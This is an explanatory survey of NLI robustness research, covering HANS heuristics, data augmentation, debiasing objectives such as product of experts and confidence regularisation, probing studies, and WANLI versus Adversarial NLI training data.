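*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed another way to find the cause, which is to train the model further on a few examples of the kind it gets wrong. If this repairs the failure without lowering accuracy on the original dataset, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If the failure remains, the model itself may be unable to handle them.

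They tried this on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, ESIM recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost when hypotheses ended in "and true is true" or "and false is not true". The accuracy lost to misspelled words was much harder to recover, even for a version of ESIM that could read individual letters. So unfamiliar text can itself cause failures that persist after fine-tuning.

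A quick repair doesn't prove that a model has learned the intended skill, though. On the stress test with numbers, 100 examples were enough for ESIM to close the gap, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on this test. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. So ESIM could have learned a new shortcut instead of arithmetic.

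Adding training examples that resemble the test also can't show whether the failures came from unfamiliar text or from shallow heuristics, because those examples make the sentences familiar and weaken the heuristics at the same time.

### Adding HANS-like examples to MultiNLI

This problem affects the fix McCoy and colleagues tried for HANS. They used the same 30 templates to generate 30,000 pairs that were not in HANS, then retrained their four models on MultiNLI's training set plus the new pairs, which were about 8% as numerous as the MultiNLI pairs.

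BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, ESIM at least 99%, and SPINN at least 90%. Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right. The fix didn't lower BERT's or ESIM's accuracy on MultiNLI, but it lowered SPINN's by 3 points and Decomposable Attention's by 6.

These scores show that BERT and ESIM can represent the distinctions HANS requires. But a model could also answer every example correctly by memorising which templates are entailments. To test for memorisation, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six templates out of the extra training data and testing the model on those six. The table compares BERT's accuracy on some of the withheld templates with its accuracy after training on MultiNLI alone.

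| Withheld template | Correct label | MultiNLI only | With the other HANS-like pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer that thanked the doctor saw the judge → The doctor saw the judge | Non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | Non-entailment | 18% | 84% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
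| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author → The athletes saw the author | Non-entailment | 1% | 44% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | Non-entailment | 39% | 8% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| The president remembered that the actors performed → The actors performed | Entailment | 99% | 43% |
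| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | Entailment | 100% | 0% |

Memorisation does not easily explain the gains on the first three templates. From other sentences, BERT had learned something that helped it reject these hypotheses.

The results on passives suggest the opposite. When McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives, the training data still contained passives that were not entailments, and BERT labeled every entailed passive as non-entailment. They suggest that it had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. When they withheld the non-entailed passives instead, BERT labeled all of those as entailment. In both cases, it apparently learned to associate passives with a label without learning who did what to whom.

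The middling scores are less certain, since each came from one trained model and BERT's accuracy on HANS varies so much with the seed.

### Can the repair reach other kinds of sentence?

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons from Dasgupta and colleagues, which use different words and a construction that isn't in HANS. On short non-entailed pairs, the HANS-like training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73%. On long ones, with phrases such as "the dog with glasses in a white dress", accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short.

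BERT got all the entailed pairs right before and after the extra training, but those are easy because the two sentences are identical.

The short comparisons are good evidence that BERT learned more than the HANS templates. The long ones show that unfamiliar text still matters, because BERT didn't apply what it had learned about word order to longer sentences.

Rozen and colleagues found similar limits. After extra training on sentences with verbs such as "lend", BERT coped well with verbs that weren't in the extra examples. But it did worse on complex sentences when the extra training used simple sentences than when it used complex ones. It generalised even less well with numbers. After 20,000 examples with numbers from 30 to 49, its accuracy stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, although it did much better on new examples within the original range. They suggest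 that it mostly memorised which number in a pair was larger.

### Does BERT lack grammar, or fail to use it?

BERT might fail on HANS because it did not learn the necessary grammar in pretraining. Or it might have learned the grammar but fail to use it, because MultiNLI has few examples in which grammar determines the label. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) calls the first explanation the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis and the second the Missed Connection Hypothesis.

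Extra training should have different effects under the two hypotheses. If BERT has not learned the grammar, it should need many examples of each construction. If it has learned the grammar but doesn't use it, a few examples of one construction should improve its answers on others.

Their best method used a hypothesis from MultiNLI as the premise and swapped its subject and object to make a new hypothesis, labeled as not entailed. For example, it paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The swap sometimes produced nonsense or a wrong label. The label would be wrong for "The buyer met the seller", which presumably entails "The seller met the buyer". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MultiNLI and trained 15 BERT models on each version.

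Adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, raised accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs from 28% to 71%. Adding 1,215 raised it to 73%, and MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Adding MultiNLI pairs with shuffled words and random labels didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from adding just any unusual sentences.

All the BERT models trained on 405 or more extra pairs averaged 100% on HANS's subject-object swaps. The sentences in those extra pairs came from MultiNLI, so HANS's template sentences remained about as unfamiliar as before. This is the best evidence that heuristics, rather than unfamiliar text, cause BERT's failures on the swaps.

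BERT also improved on constructions that weren't in the extra data. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on non-entailed overlap pairs with relative clauses, and from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases, such as "the judge behind the manager". By McCoy and colleagues' counts, 405 extra non-entailed pairs would lower the share of entailments among full-overlap pairs only from 89% to about 76%. Overlap still predicted the label well, so BERT probably improved because it learned from the new pairs that word order matters.

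But part of the gain came from answering "entailment" less often. A model that just gives that answer less often improves on the non-entailed pairs and gets worse on the entailed ones. The average of the two accuracies separates this effect from a better ability to tell the pairs apart.

| Part of HANS | Entailed: before → after | Non-entailed: before → after | Average: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
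| Lexical overlap | 96% → 77% | 28% → 73% | 62.0% → 75.0% |
| Subsequence | 99% → 85% | 5% → 23% | 52.0% → 54.0% |
| Constituent | 99% → 97% | 13% → 18% | 56.0% → 57.5% |

The "after" figures are for 1,215 extra pairs. BERT became clearly better at the overlap pairs but hardly better at the other two groups. Some apparent gains on single templates are therefore misleading. For example, accuracy rose from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", but BERT began to reject many entailments in which the hypothesis was also an unbroken run of words from the premise.

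Passives again improved least. Accuracy on non-entailed passives rose only from 1% to 13%, and extra training on passive sentences did no better. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT mostly fails to use grammar it already has, but may lack a good enough representation of passives. McCoy and colleagues' results on withheld passives fit this account. BERT can score 100% on passives when it has seen both entailed and non-entailed examples, but it doesn't seem to work out the right answer for one kind from the other.

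### Do gains on one test set predict gains on another?

If models failed on every new dataset for the same reason, a version of a model that did better on one should usually do better on the rest. Boglioni and colleagues tested this in December 2025 by fine-tuning OPT and OLMo2 models on a few SNLI or MultiNLI pairs. They tested each model repeatedly during training, on the dataset it was learning and on seven others, including HANS and Adversarial NLI.

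Scores on two test sets may rise together just because the model is getting better at the task in general. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score at the same point in training. The difference between the actual score and the prediction is the residual:

eₜ = (score on the other test set at time t) − (score predicted from in-distribution accuracy at time t)

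They then measured the correlation between the residuals for each pair of test sets. A positive correlation means that a model that does better than expected on one set tends to do so on the other.

Scores on the same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models didn't show stronger correlations on average. Final scores on one test were also a poor guide to scores on another. After training on 128 MultiNLI pairs, the largest OPT and OLMo2 models scored within two points of each other on MultiNLI. On Adversarial NLI, where guessing would score 50%, OPT scored 53.0% and OLMo2 scored 68.3%.

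These results are evidence against a general ability to cope with unfamiliar text that improves scores on every dataset. They also give no sign that a single heuristic causes all the failures. But they are weak evidence about HANS. Many models scored close to chance on it, which leaves little real variation to correlate, and the overall HANS score hides the difference between scores on its entailed and non-entailed halves. The experiment also had no neutral pairs, so it can't show how much differences in labelling convention matter.

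### Changing a word but not the reasoning

HANS breaks a shortcut and also changes the text. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) tried to change the words while leaving the shortcuts intact. They replaced a noun, verb or adjective that appears in both sentences with the same new word in each. For example, if a yellow dog is running in a field, then a yellow dog is running outdoors, and the inference still holds when "yellow" is replaced with "teenage" in both sentences.

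Masked language models, which predict hidden words, suggested the replacements. A new word had to be at least as likely in its context as the original, belong to the same word class and not already appear in either sentence. These rules preserve the reasoning, grammar and word overlap. They also preserve many annotation artefacts, since hypothesis-only models still scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MultiNLI variants. In samples the researchers checked by hand, 91% to 100% of the variants were fluent and kept the original label.

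Models did nearly as well on the individual variants as on the original pairs, which suggests that small changes in wording were not enough to confuse them.

Zgreabăn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models generalise poorly, because the models were inconsistent across variants of the same pair. Under their stricter measure, a model gets credit for a pair only if it labels a minimum share of the pair's variants correctly. Most models matched their original accuracy only when that share was about half, and scored significantly lower when it was 60% or more.

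This is a weaker result than it sounds. Let X be the share of a pair's variants that a model gets right, and let c be the share required for credit. The strict score is then P(X ≥ c), and ordinary accuracy on the variants is its average over all values of c:

mean of X = ∫₀¹ P(X ≥ c) dc

The strict score never rises as c increases. If its average over c is close to the model's original accuracy, it will normally start above that accuracy and fall below it at some value of c. Suppose a model gets all the variants right for 85% of pairs, half of them right for 10%, and none right for 5%. Its accuracy on the variants is 90%. If it also got 90% of the original pairs right, its strict score would drop below 90% as soon as c passed one half, even though it treats most pairs consistently.

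The size of the drop at high values of c is more informative, but under such a strict requirement even rare mistakes can cause a large drop. When models labelled an original pair correctly, they also labelled 97% of its variants correctly. If the mistakes on the other 3% were random, the models would label all 20 variants correctly for only about 54% of these pairs.

*MERGE* shows that a harmless change of one word sometimes changes a model's answer, but not that unfamiliar words could cause failures as large as those on HANS. Since the method picks likely replacements, it also provides little evidence about text that is unfamiliar in other ways, such as longer sentences or new constructions.

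### What does this decide for each test set?

BERT's failures on HANS come mainly from shallow heuristics. Almost all its errors are in the direction the heuristics predict, it makes similar errors on captions, and training on a few hundred rearranged MultiNLI sentences fixes much of the failure on overlap pairs. The evidence is weaker for subsequence and constituent pairs, because that training barely improved BERT's ability to judge them. Its errors on passives may reflect a real gap in its knowledge of grammar.

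Models lose almost no accuracy on MultiNLI's mismatched sets, whose premises come from genres absent from the training data. This suggests that unfamiliar premises alone needn't do much harm, but shallow heuristics also still work on these sets.

Models lose accuracy when they are trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, or the reverse. The cause could be unfamiliar text, artefacts left by the hypothesis writers' habits, or both. The premises and the artefacts change together, so we can't tell from the transfer scores how much each contributes. Separating them would require hypotheses about MultiNLI's premises without MultiNLI's artefacts, or new kinds of premise paired with hypotheses that keep those artefacts.

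The labelling convention causes part of the deficit on SICK, but correcting SICK's labels would remove less than half of it. Unfamiliar negation and reliance on overlap may both contribute to the rest. More robust models can't fix the labelling problem, because no single answer is right for both datasets when they label the same pair differently. The input would have to specify which convention applies, for example by including whether both sentences describe the same scene.

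The evidence doesn't settle why models fail on Adversarial NLI, because the dataset's premises, artefacts and method of selecting examples all differ from MultiNLI's. Training on it raises scores, but this both makes the text more familiar and teaches models the new writers' habits. A fairer test would follow Min and colleagues' approach and teach one suspected missing skill, such as working out dates, using only sentences from MultiNLI.

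## Can a different training objective remove the heuristics?

Different training objectives can make a model rely less on heuristics, but none has removed them. The best-known methods raise BERT-base's overall accuracy on HANS from just over 60% to about 69%. They keep MultiNLI's training pairs and change the loss. The ordinary loss for one example is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct label y.

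### Start with a model that can only take the shortcut

Most of these methods first train a weak model that can do little except use the shortcut. They use a hypothesis-only baseline to capture annotation artefacts. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) captures word overlap with a linear classifier that has five features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. If the weak model gives the right label a high probability, the example is easy to get right without real inference, so the main model should learn less from it.

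Let b_j be the weak model's probability for label j, and p_j the main model's. Clark and colleagues compared two main ways of using the weak model:

reweighting: loss = −(1 − b_y) log p_y

product of experts: loss = −log p̂_y, where p̂_j = p_j b_j / Σₖ pₖ bₖ

Reweighting multiplies the ordinary loss by the probability that the weak model gives to the wrong labels. The product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities, rescales the products to add up to one, and trains the main model to make the combined answer right. In both cases, researchers test the main model alone.

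Suppose the weak model gives entailment a probability of 95% and the other two labels 2.5% each, while the main model gives each label a third. The gradient determines how strongly the example pushes up the main model's score for the correct label. Its size is 1 − p_y in ordinary training, (1 − b_y)(1 − p_y) with reweighting, and 1 − p̂_y with the product of experts.

| Correct label | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts |
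|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (weak model right) | 0.667 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| Neutral (weak model wrong) | 0.667 | 0.650 | 0.975 |

If the correct label is entailment, the gradient is close to zero, and the main model learns almost nothing from the pair. If it is neutral, the product of experts gives a larger gradient than ordinary training does, while reweighting gives one of about the same size.

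Such confident cases are a minority in MultiNLI. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found in *Mind the Trade-off* that a similar overlap model gave the correct label a probability above 80% on only 12% of the examples.

Reweighting helps little if the weak model is about equally sure of every example. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding a token to each MultiNLI hypothesis that usually ruled out one of the three labels. The weak model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% almost every time, so nearly all the weights were the same. When the tokens were random at test time, reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%. The product of experts reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained with random tokens.

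The product of experts has a different weakness because it assumes that the shortcut is independent of everything else in the pair once the label is known. If the main model can predict when the weak model is likely to be wrong, it may learn to cancel out the weak model's answer, and it keeps doing so when tested alone. Clark and colleagues designed the "learned-mixin" to prevent this by raising b_j to the power g(x), which the main model learns for each example. But g(x) can shrink to zero, which brings back ordinary training, so they also tried a version that penalizes this.

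### Teach the model to be less sure

Utama and colleagues wanted the main model to keep learning from the easy examples. In their method, confidence regularisation, they first train an ordinary BERT as a teacher. They then flatten its probabilities t_j according to how well the weak model does on the example:

new target for label j = t_j^(1 − b_y) / Σₖ tₖ^(1 − b_y)

A second BERT learns to reproduce these targets. Suppose the teacher assigns 98% to entailment and 1% to each of the other labels. If the weak model assigns 95% to the correct label, the targets become about 39%, 31% and 31%. If the weak model assigns almost no probability to the correct label, the targets stay close to the teacher's.

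When the model doesn't yet favour any label, confidence regularisation's targets push it towards entailment about as weakly as the product of experts does. Later in training, once the model gives entailment a probability of 98%, the product of experts barely changes that probability, but confidence regularisation pushes it back towards 39%.

Reweighting, the product of experts and confidence regularisation all require someone to know which features carry the shortcut, unless the weak model can find the shortcut on its own. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, also tested weak models that were given no information about overlap. One was TinyBERT, with only 4.4 million parameters, and another was a full-size BERT trained on about 2,000 examples. This approach assumes that a small or barely trained model learns shortcuts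 before it learns anything better.

### Train on the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used no weak model. They divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the pair contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group was entailments with one of these words, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples in their version of the dataset. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a model can neglect this group at little cost. Worst-group training instead minimises

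max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high.

| BERT's training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Each group sampled equally often | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Worst-group | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The worst-group scores have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 11-point gain is well beyond chance. Sampling the groups equally often didn't help, apparently because training then gave too much weight to the rarest group.

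Worst-group training worked only when it stopped early. With longer training, BERT got at least 99% of every group's training examples right under either objective. The worst group's training loss was then close to zero, so worst-group training had little left to improve, and the resulting model got only 66.4% of new examples from that group right.

This method requires knowing the group of every training example. A program can assign the groups by searching for four negation words, but someone must first suspect that negation is a problem. These groups also can't show whether a model relies on word overlap.

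### Scores on MultiNLI and HANS

Clark and colleagues average their scores over eight runs of BERT-base, and Utama and colleagues average theirs over five. The scores for the two halves of HANS are averages over its three heuristics.

| Training | MultiNLI matched | HANS, all | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: ordinary | 84.2% | 62.4% | 98.4% | 26.4% |
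| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 77.7% | 60.6% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% | 98.1% | 29.9% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 84.0% | 66.2% | 96.1% | 36.2% |
| Utama and colleagues: ordinary | 84.3% | 61.1% | – | – |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 69.1% | – | – |

The product of experts nearly tripled BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half, but BERT then labeled more than a third of the entailed pairs as non-entailed. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from predicting "entailment" less often. The effect was even stronger in Clark and colleagues' ESIM-like model, which gained 29 points on the non-entailed half but lost 23 on the entailed half, so its overall accuracy rose only from 50.6% to 53.7%.

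Overall accuracy by heuristic shows where BERT became better at telling the pairs apart.

| Training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: ordinary | 72.7% | 53.7% | 60.8% |
| Reweighting | 72.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| Product of experts | 67.5% | 66.2% | 70.1% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 78.5% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Utama and colleagues: ordinary | 72.4% | 52.7% | 57.9% |
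| Confidence regularisation | 73.3% | 66.5% | 67.2% |

Three of the four methods raised accuracy on the subsequence and constituent pairs by about 10 points or more, but left accuracy on the overlap pairs unchanged or lowered it. Adding rearranged sentences to the training data, by contrast, helped almost only on the overlap pairs, so combining it with one of these three methods might work well.

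Utama and colleagues also used a hypothesis-only weak model and tested on MultiNLI's Hard sets. BERT's accuracy on the matched Hard set rose from 76.8% to 79.8% with the product of experts and to 78.3% with confidence regularisation. On ordinary matched pairs, BERT scored 83.5% with the product of experts and 84.6% with confidence regularisation.

### How much of the gain is real?

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they used HANS, their test set, to choose the strength of the learned-mixin's penalty, because they had no suitable development set. Their reweighting and product of experts have no such setting. But two of the weak model's five features are whether the premise contains all the hypothesis's words and whether it contains them as a subsequence, and HANS tests both of these heuristics. The scores therefore show what is possible when researchers already know which heuristics the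 test targets, and are weaker evidence about shortcuts that nobody has found yet.

Variation between random seeds is a weaker objection to the main gains. Across five runs of each method, Utama and colleagues' scores had standard deviations of 1.1 points for ordinary training and 1.2 for confidence regularisation, so the eight-point gain is about 11 standard errors. Their product of experts averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so these results don't establish whether it or confidence regularisation is better on HANS.

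Part of that eight-point gain does not depend on knowing the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues trained the second BERT on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, it scored 64.4% on HANS, 3.3 points above the ordinary model. Min and colleagues found that longer training alone can also help, so a fair comparison needs an ordinary model trained for just as long.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the product of experts on the shortcuts their system had found. BERT's HANS accuracy rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.0%. A variant that also balanced the groups scored about one point higher on BERT, a difference small enough to be noise. BERT trained with the product of experts still scored below 30% on all three rounds of Adversarial NLI, which is worse than guessing.

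The product of experts lowers ordinary accuracy slightly but consistently, by 1.3 points in Clark and colleagues' experiments and by 1.6 on the matched test set in Utama and colleagues'. Utama and colleagues traced most of the loss to examples that are easy for the weak model, from which the main model had learned little. Putting the weak model back at test time restored the lost accuracy but also brought back the failures on HANS.

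### The shortcut can remain inside the model

A model that stops giving the shortcut's answer may still represent the shortcut internally. Mendelson and Belinkov tested for this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal representation of a pair. The probe had to tell whether the premise contained all the hypothesis's words. They measured how compactly the probe could encode the answers:

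compression = bits needed without the representation / bits needed with it

A higher value means the information is easier to extract. The table shows some of their results for models trained on MultiNLI, averaged over five seeds. TinyBERT was the weak model in both altered versions. Debiased focal loss reweights each example by (1 − b_y)^γ, where a larger γ suppresses easy examples more strongly.

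| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, both models trained together | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% |
| Debiased focal loss, weak model trained first | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Every method tested on MultiNLI made overlap easier to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did. Raising γ from 1 to 4 also made it steadily easier, which is better evidence than a comparison between different methods. Across methods, the correlations between extractability and the gain on HANS were only 0.36 and 0.63 for the two kinds of overlap, and with eight models, neither is statistically significant. On SNLI, however, confidence regularisation improved HANS scores without making overlap easier to extract.

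These results don't mean that the methods failed, because a model may need to detect full overlap to treat such pairs more carefully. Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments suggest that BERT uses overlap detection to reach its better answers, and Mendelson and Belinkov accept that the extra information could be useful. But their finding does mean that a better HANS score doesn't prove that a model no longer encodes the shortcut. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the test on MultiNLI and found that every method except its own, DCT, again made several shortcuts easier to extract.

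### Describing the shortcut to a large language model

Ordinary fine-tuning still leaves much larger models with the same bias on HANS. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MultiNLI examples with neutral and contradiction merged. Instead of building a weak model, they described the shortcut in words. A positive instruction told the model to use the full meaning of both sentences, and a negative one told it to use shallow lexical heuristics. The loss was

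L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

L₀ is the ordinary loss, and L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the same correct answer when the prompt also contains the positive or the negative instruction. The minus sign penalises the model for answering correctly when given the bad advice. The signal is crude because the heuristics often lead to the correct answer. The researchers set γ to only 0.1 and left out both instructions at test time.

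| Model and training | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, all | MultiNLI matched, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 99.9% | 39.2% | 69.6% | 92.0% |
| Llama, positive instruction in the prompt | 98.9% | 42.3% | 70.6% | 91.7% |
| Llama, new loss | 98.7% | 47.5% | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, ordinary | 99.2% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen, positive instruction in the prompt | 99.5% | 43.4% | 71.5% | 92.8% |
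| Qwen, new loss | 99.0% | 50.3% | 74.7% | 92.9% |

The new loss raised the two models' scores by 8.3 and 5.2 points on the non-entailed half and lowered them by at most 1.2 points on the entailed half, a much better trade-off than BERT got from the product of experts. Both models still labeled about half of the non-entailed pairs as entailed.

Gao and colleagues didn't use HANS to choose settings, but their instructions name all three of its heuristics. They also don't report how much these scores vary across seeds. The HANS comparison leaves out a model trained on both instructions without the minus sign. That model had done much better than ordinary fine-tuning on their test of toxic comments, so the minus sign may contribute less than the extra prompts.

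Other recent work tries to remove shortcuts without naming them in advance. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on HANS and on PAWS, a paraphrase test with high word overlap, a method that finds biases automatically beat both ordinary fine-tuning and a method based on prior knowledge of the biases. The prior-knowledge method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on PAWS, so knowledge of one task's shortcuts may not help with another.

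Removing one shortcut can also expose another. *Peel, Don't Whack* shows this with a simple linear model that adds up the evidence for each label. Suppose real inference contributes 1 towards the correct label, negation contributes 1, and misleading overlap subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5, so the model is right. If training removes only its reliance on negation, the total falls to −0.5 and the model is wrong. The analysis is about training on edited examples, but a loss that targets a single shortcut could plausibly have the same effect. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) found that large language models did much worse on examples combining several biases than on HANS. Debiasing methods generally helped, but accuracy remained poor on examples with five biases.

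## Do machine-generated and jointly written datasets train sturdier models than adversarial ones?

RoBERTa trained on WANLI, a dataset written mostly by a language model and labelled by people, scores almost nine points higher on HANS than RoBERTa trained on Adversarial NLI (ANLI). Models trained on GNLI, which language models both wrote and labelled, are better at spotting factual errors than models trained on ANLI. But the three datasets also differ in size, source text and labelling rules, so these gains may not come from how the examples were written.

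### New instructions for human writers

Researchers first tried to improve the data by changing what human writers do. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had professional annotators write 8,500 training pairs under each of five protocols. One protocol copied MultiNLI's instructions. The other four had annotators read a whole paragraph as the premise, edit a copy of the premise, edit a similar sentence, or write sentences that were true or false of one premise but not of a similar second one.

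They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each set. Their main test was whether this helped after further training on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks.

| Protocol | Hypothesis only, own data | Both sentences, tested on MultiNLI | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI's instructions | 57.9% | 81.5% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | 48.3% | 78.2% | 70.3 |
| Edit a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 79.8% | 69.6 |
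| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.6% | 70.3 |
| Contrast two premises (no neutral pairs) | – | – | 69.2 |
| No NLI training | – | – | 67.3 |

All four changes weakened the links between single words and labels, but none made the data more useful for other tasks. Bowman and colleagues concluded that artefacts are a tolerable side effect of letting people write freely. However, none of their tests targets shortcuts as directly as HANS does, so a model trained on the edited sentences might still have relied less on heuristics.

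They also report that ANLI is less useful than MultiNLI when the training sets are the same size. This is weak evidence about adversarial data, because they drew their 8,500 "ANLI" examples from a pool that also included SNLI and MultiNLI. Judging by the sizes of the three datasets, only about 15% of the sample came from adversarial collection and half from SNLI's photo captions.

Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, tried collecting examples without having workers write them. A program paired similar sentences from news or Wikipedia, or paired an English Wikipedia sentence with a machine translation of its foreign counterpart. Workers only labeled the pairs, so the same budget bought about twice as many examples as when workers wrote them.

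RoBERTa averaged 56.6% over nine test sets when trained on news pairs with human-written hypotheses, and 52.8% when trained on the automatic news pairs. With training pairs from Wikipedia, human-written hypotheses and similar sentences gave nearly equal averages of 53.6% and 53.8%, while translations gave 48.7%. One likely problem is that automatic pairing strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. In the automatic news pairs, the two sentences shared 47% of their distinct words when the label was entailment and 22% or 23% otherwise. In the pairs with human-written hypotheses, the figures were 24% and 18%.

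Vania and colleagues suggested having a large language model such as GPT-3 write pairs from scratch, but warned that this might add biases that are hard to diagnose.

### How GPT-3 and crowdworkers made WANLI

For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used a four-stage process in which GPT-3 imitated MultiNLI pairs that a model had not labelled consistently.

1. **Finding seeds.** They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI for five epochs, or passes through the data. A training pair counts as ambiguous if the model's probability for the correct label varies a lot between epochs. They took the most ambiguous quarter as seeds, and added to each seed the four pairs with the same label that RoBERTa represented most similarly. The five pairs in a group often required the same kind of reasoning.
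2. **Generating.** GPT-3 Curie, the second-largest version, read each group and wrote up to five new pairs with the same relationship. In one seed, a 5% chance that a part is free of defects becomes a 95% chance that it has one. GPT-3 wrote a premise in which 1% of the seats were vacant and a hypothesis in which 99% were occupied. This stage produced 372,404 pairs.
3. **Filtering.** They threw out obvious failures, including 79,278 pairs whose two sentences were identical, and kept the half of the rest that seemed most ambiguous.
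4. **Reviewing.** Two crowdworkers read each of 118,724 pairs without seeing the intended label. They could discard the pair, revise it or leave it alone, and they chose a label unless they discarded it.

The final dataset has 107,885 pairs, 102,885 of them for training. Only 3.54% contain a human revision, because Liu and colleagues kept a revision only if both workers made one. In trials, workers who revised freely often brought back the familiar artefacts.

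The third stage needed a way to estimate ambiguity for pairs that had no label and that RoBERTa had never trained on. Liu and colleagues used the saved copy of the model from each epoch. If p_e(y | xᵢ) is the probability that the copy from epoch e gives label y for pair xᵢ, the estimated max variability is

σᵢ = max over labels y of [standard deviation over epochs e of p_e(y | xᵢ)]

For example, if the five copies give "neutral" probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the standard deviation for that label is 0.23. If every copy gives the same probabilities, σᵢ is zero. This estimate is a rough guide. On MultiNLI pairs held out of training, it had a correlation of 0.53 with the variability measured when the same pairs were in the training data.

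The filter and adversarial collection select different examples. If every copy of RoBERTa is confidently wrong about a pair, σᵢ is low and the filter tends to drop the pair, though an ANLI writer would have earned a bonus for it. WANLI still depends on RoBERTa, since the filter used the model's uncertainty to select which pairs reached the reviewers.

### WANLI against Adversarial NLI

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on several training sets and tested each model on the same challenge sets, including Diagnostics, a small set of expert-chosen examples that cover many features of language.

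| Training data | Training pairs | HANS | ANLI | Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.08% | 32.37% | 68.47% |
| MultiNLI, random subset | 103,000 | 71.15% | 28.99% | 64.67% |
| MultiNLI and ANLI | 556,000 | 77.94% | 53.84% (in-distribution) | 66.84% |
| ANLI | 163,000 | 80.58% | 55.21% (in-distribution) | 65.67% |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.00% | 36.78% | 71.64% |
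| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.28% | 41.12% | 72.73% |
| ANLI and WANLI | 266,000 | 88.58% | 56.59% (in-distribution) | 72.82% |

The best comparison between joint and adversarial writing is WANLI alone against ANLI alone. Training on WANLI gives scores 8.7 points higher on HANS and 7.1 higher on Diagnostics, although WANLI is the smaller dataset. The HANS gain is far larger than RoBERTa-large's usual variation between seeds, which is about one point. It also can't come just from answering "entailment" less often. The WANLI-trained model's accuracy averages 89.28% across the two halves of HANS, so it must get at least 78.5% of each half right.

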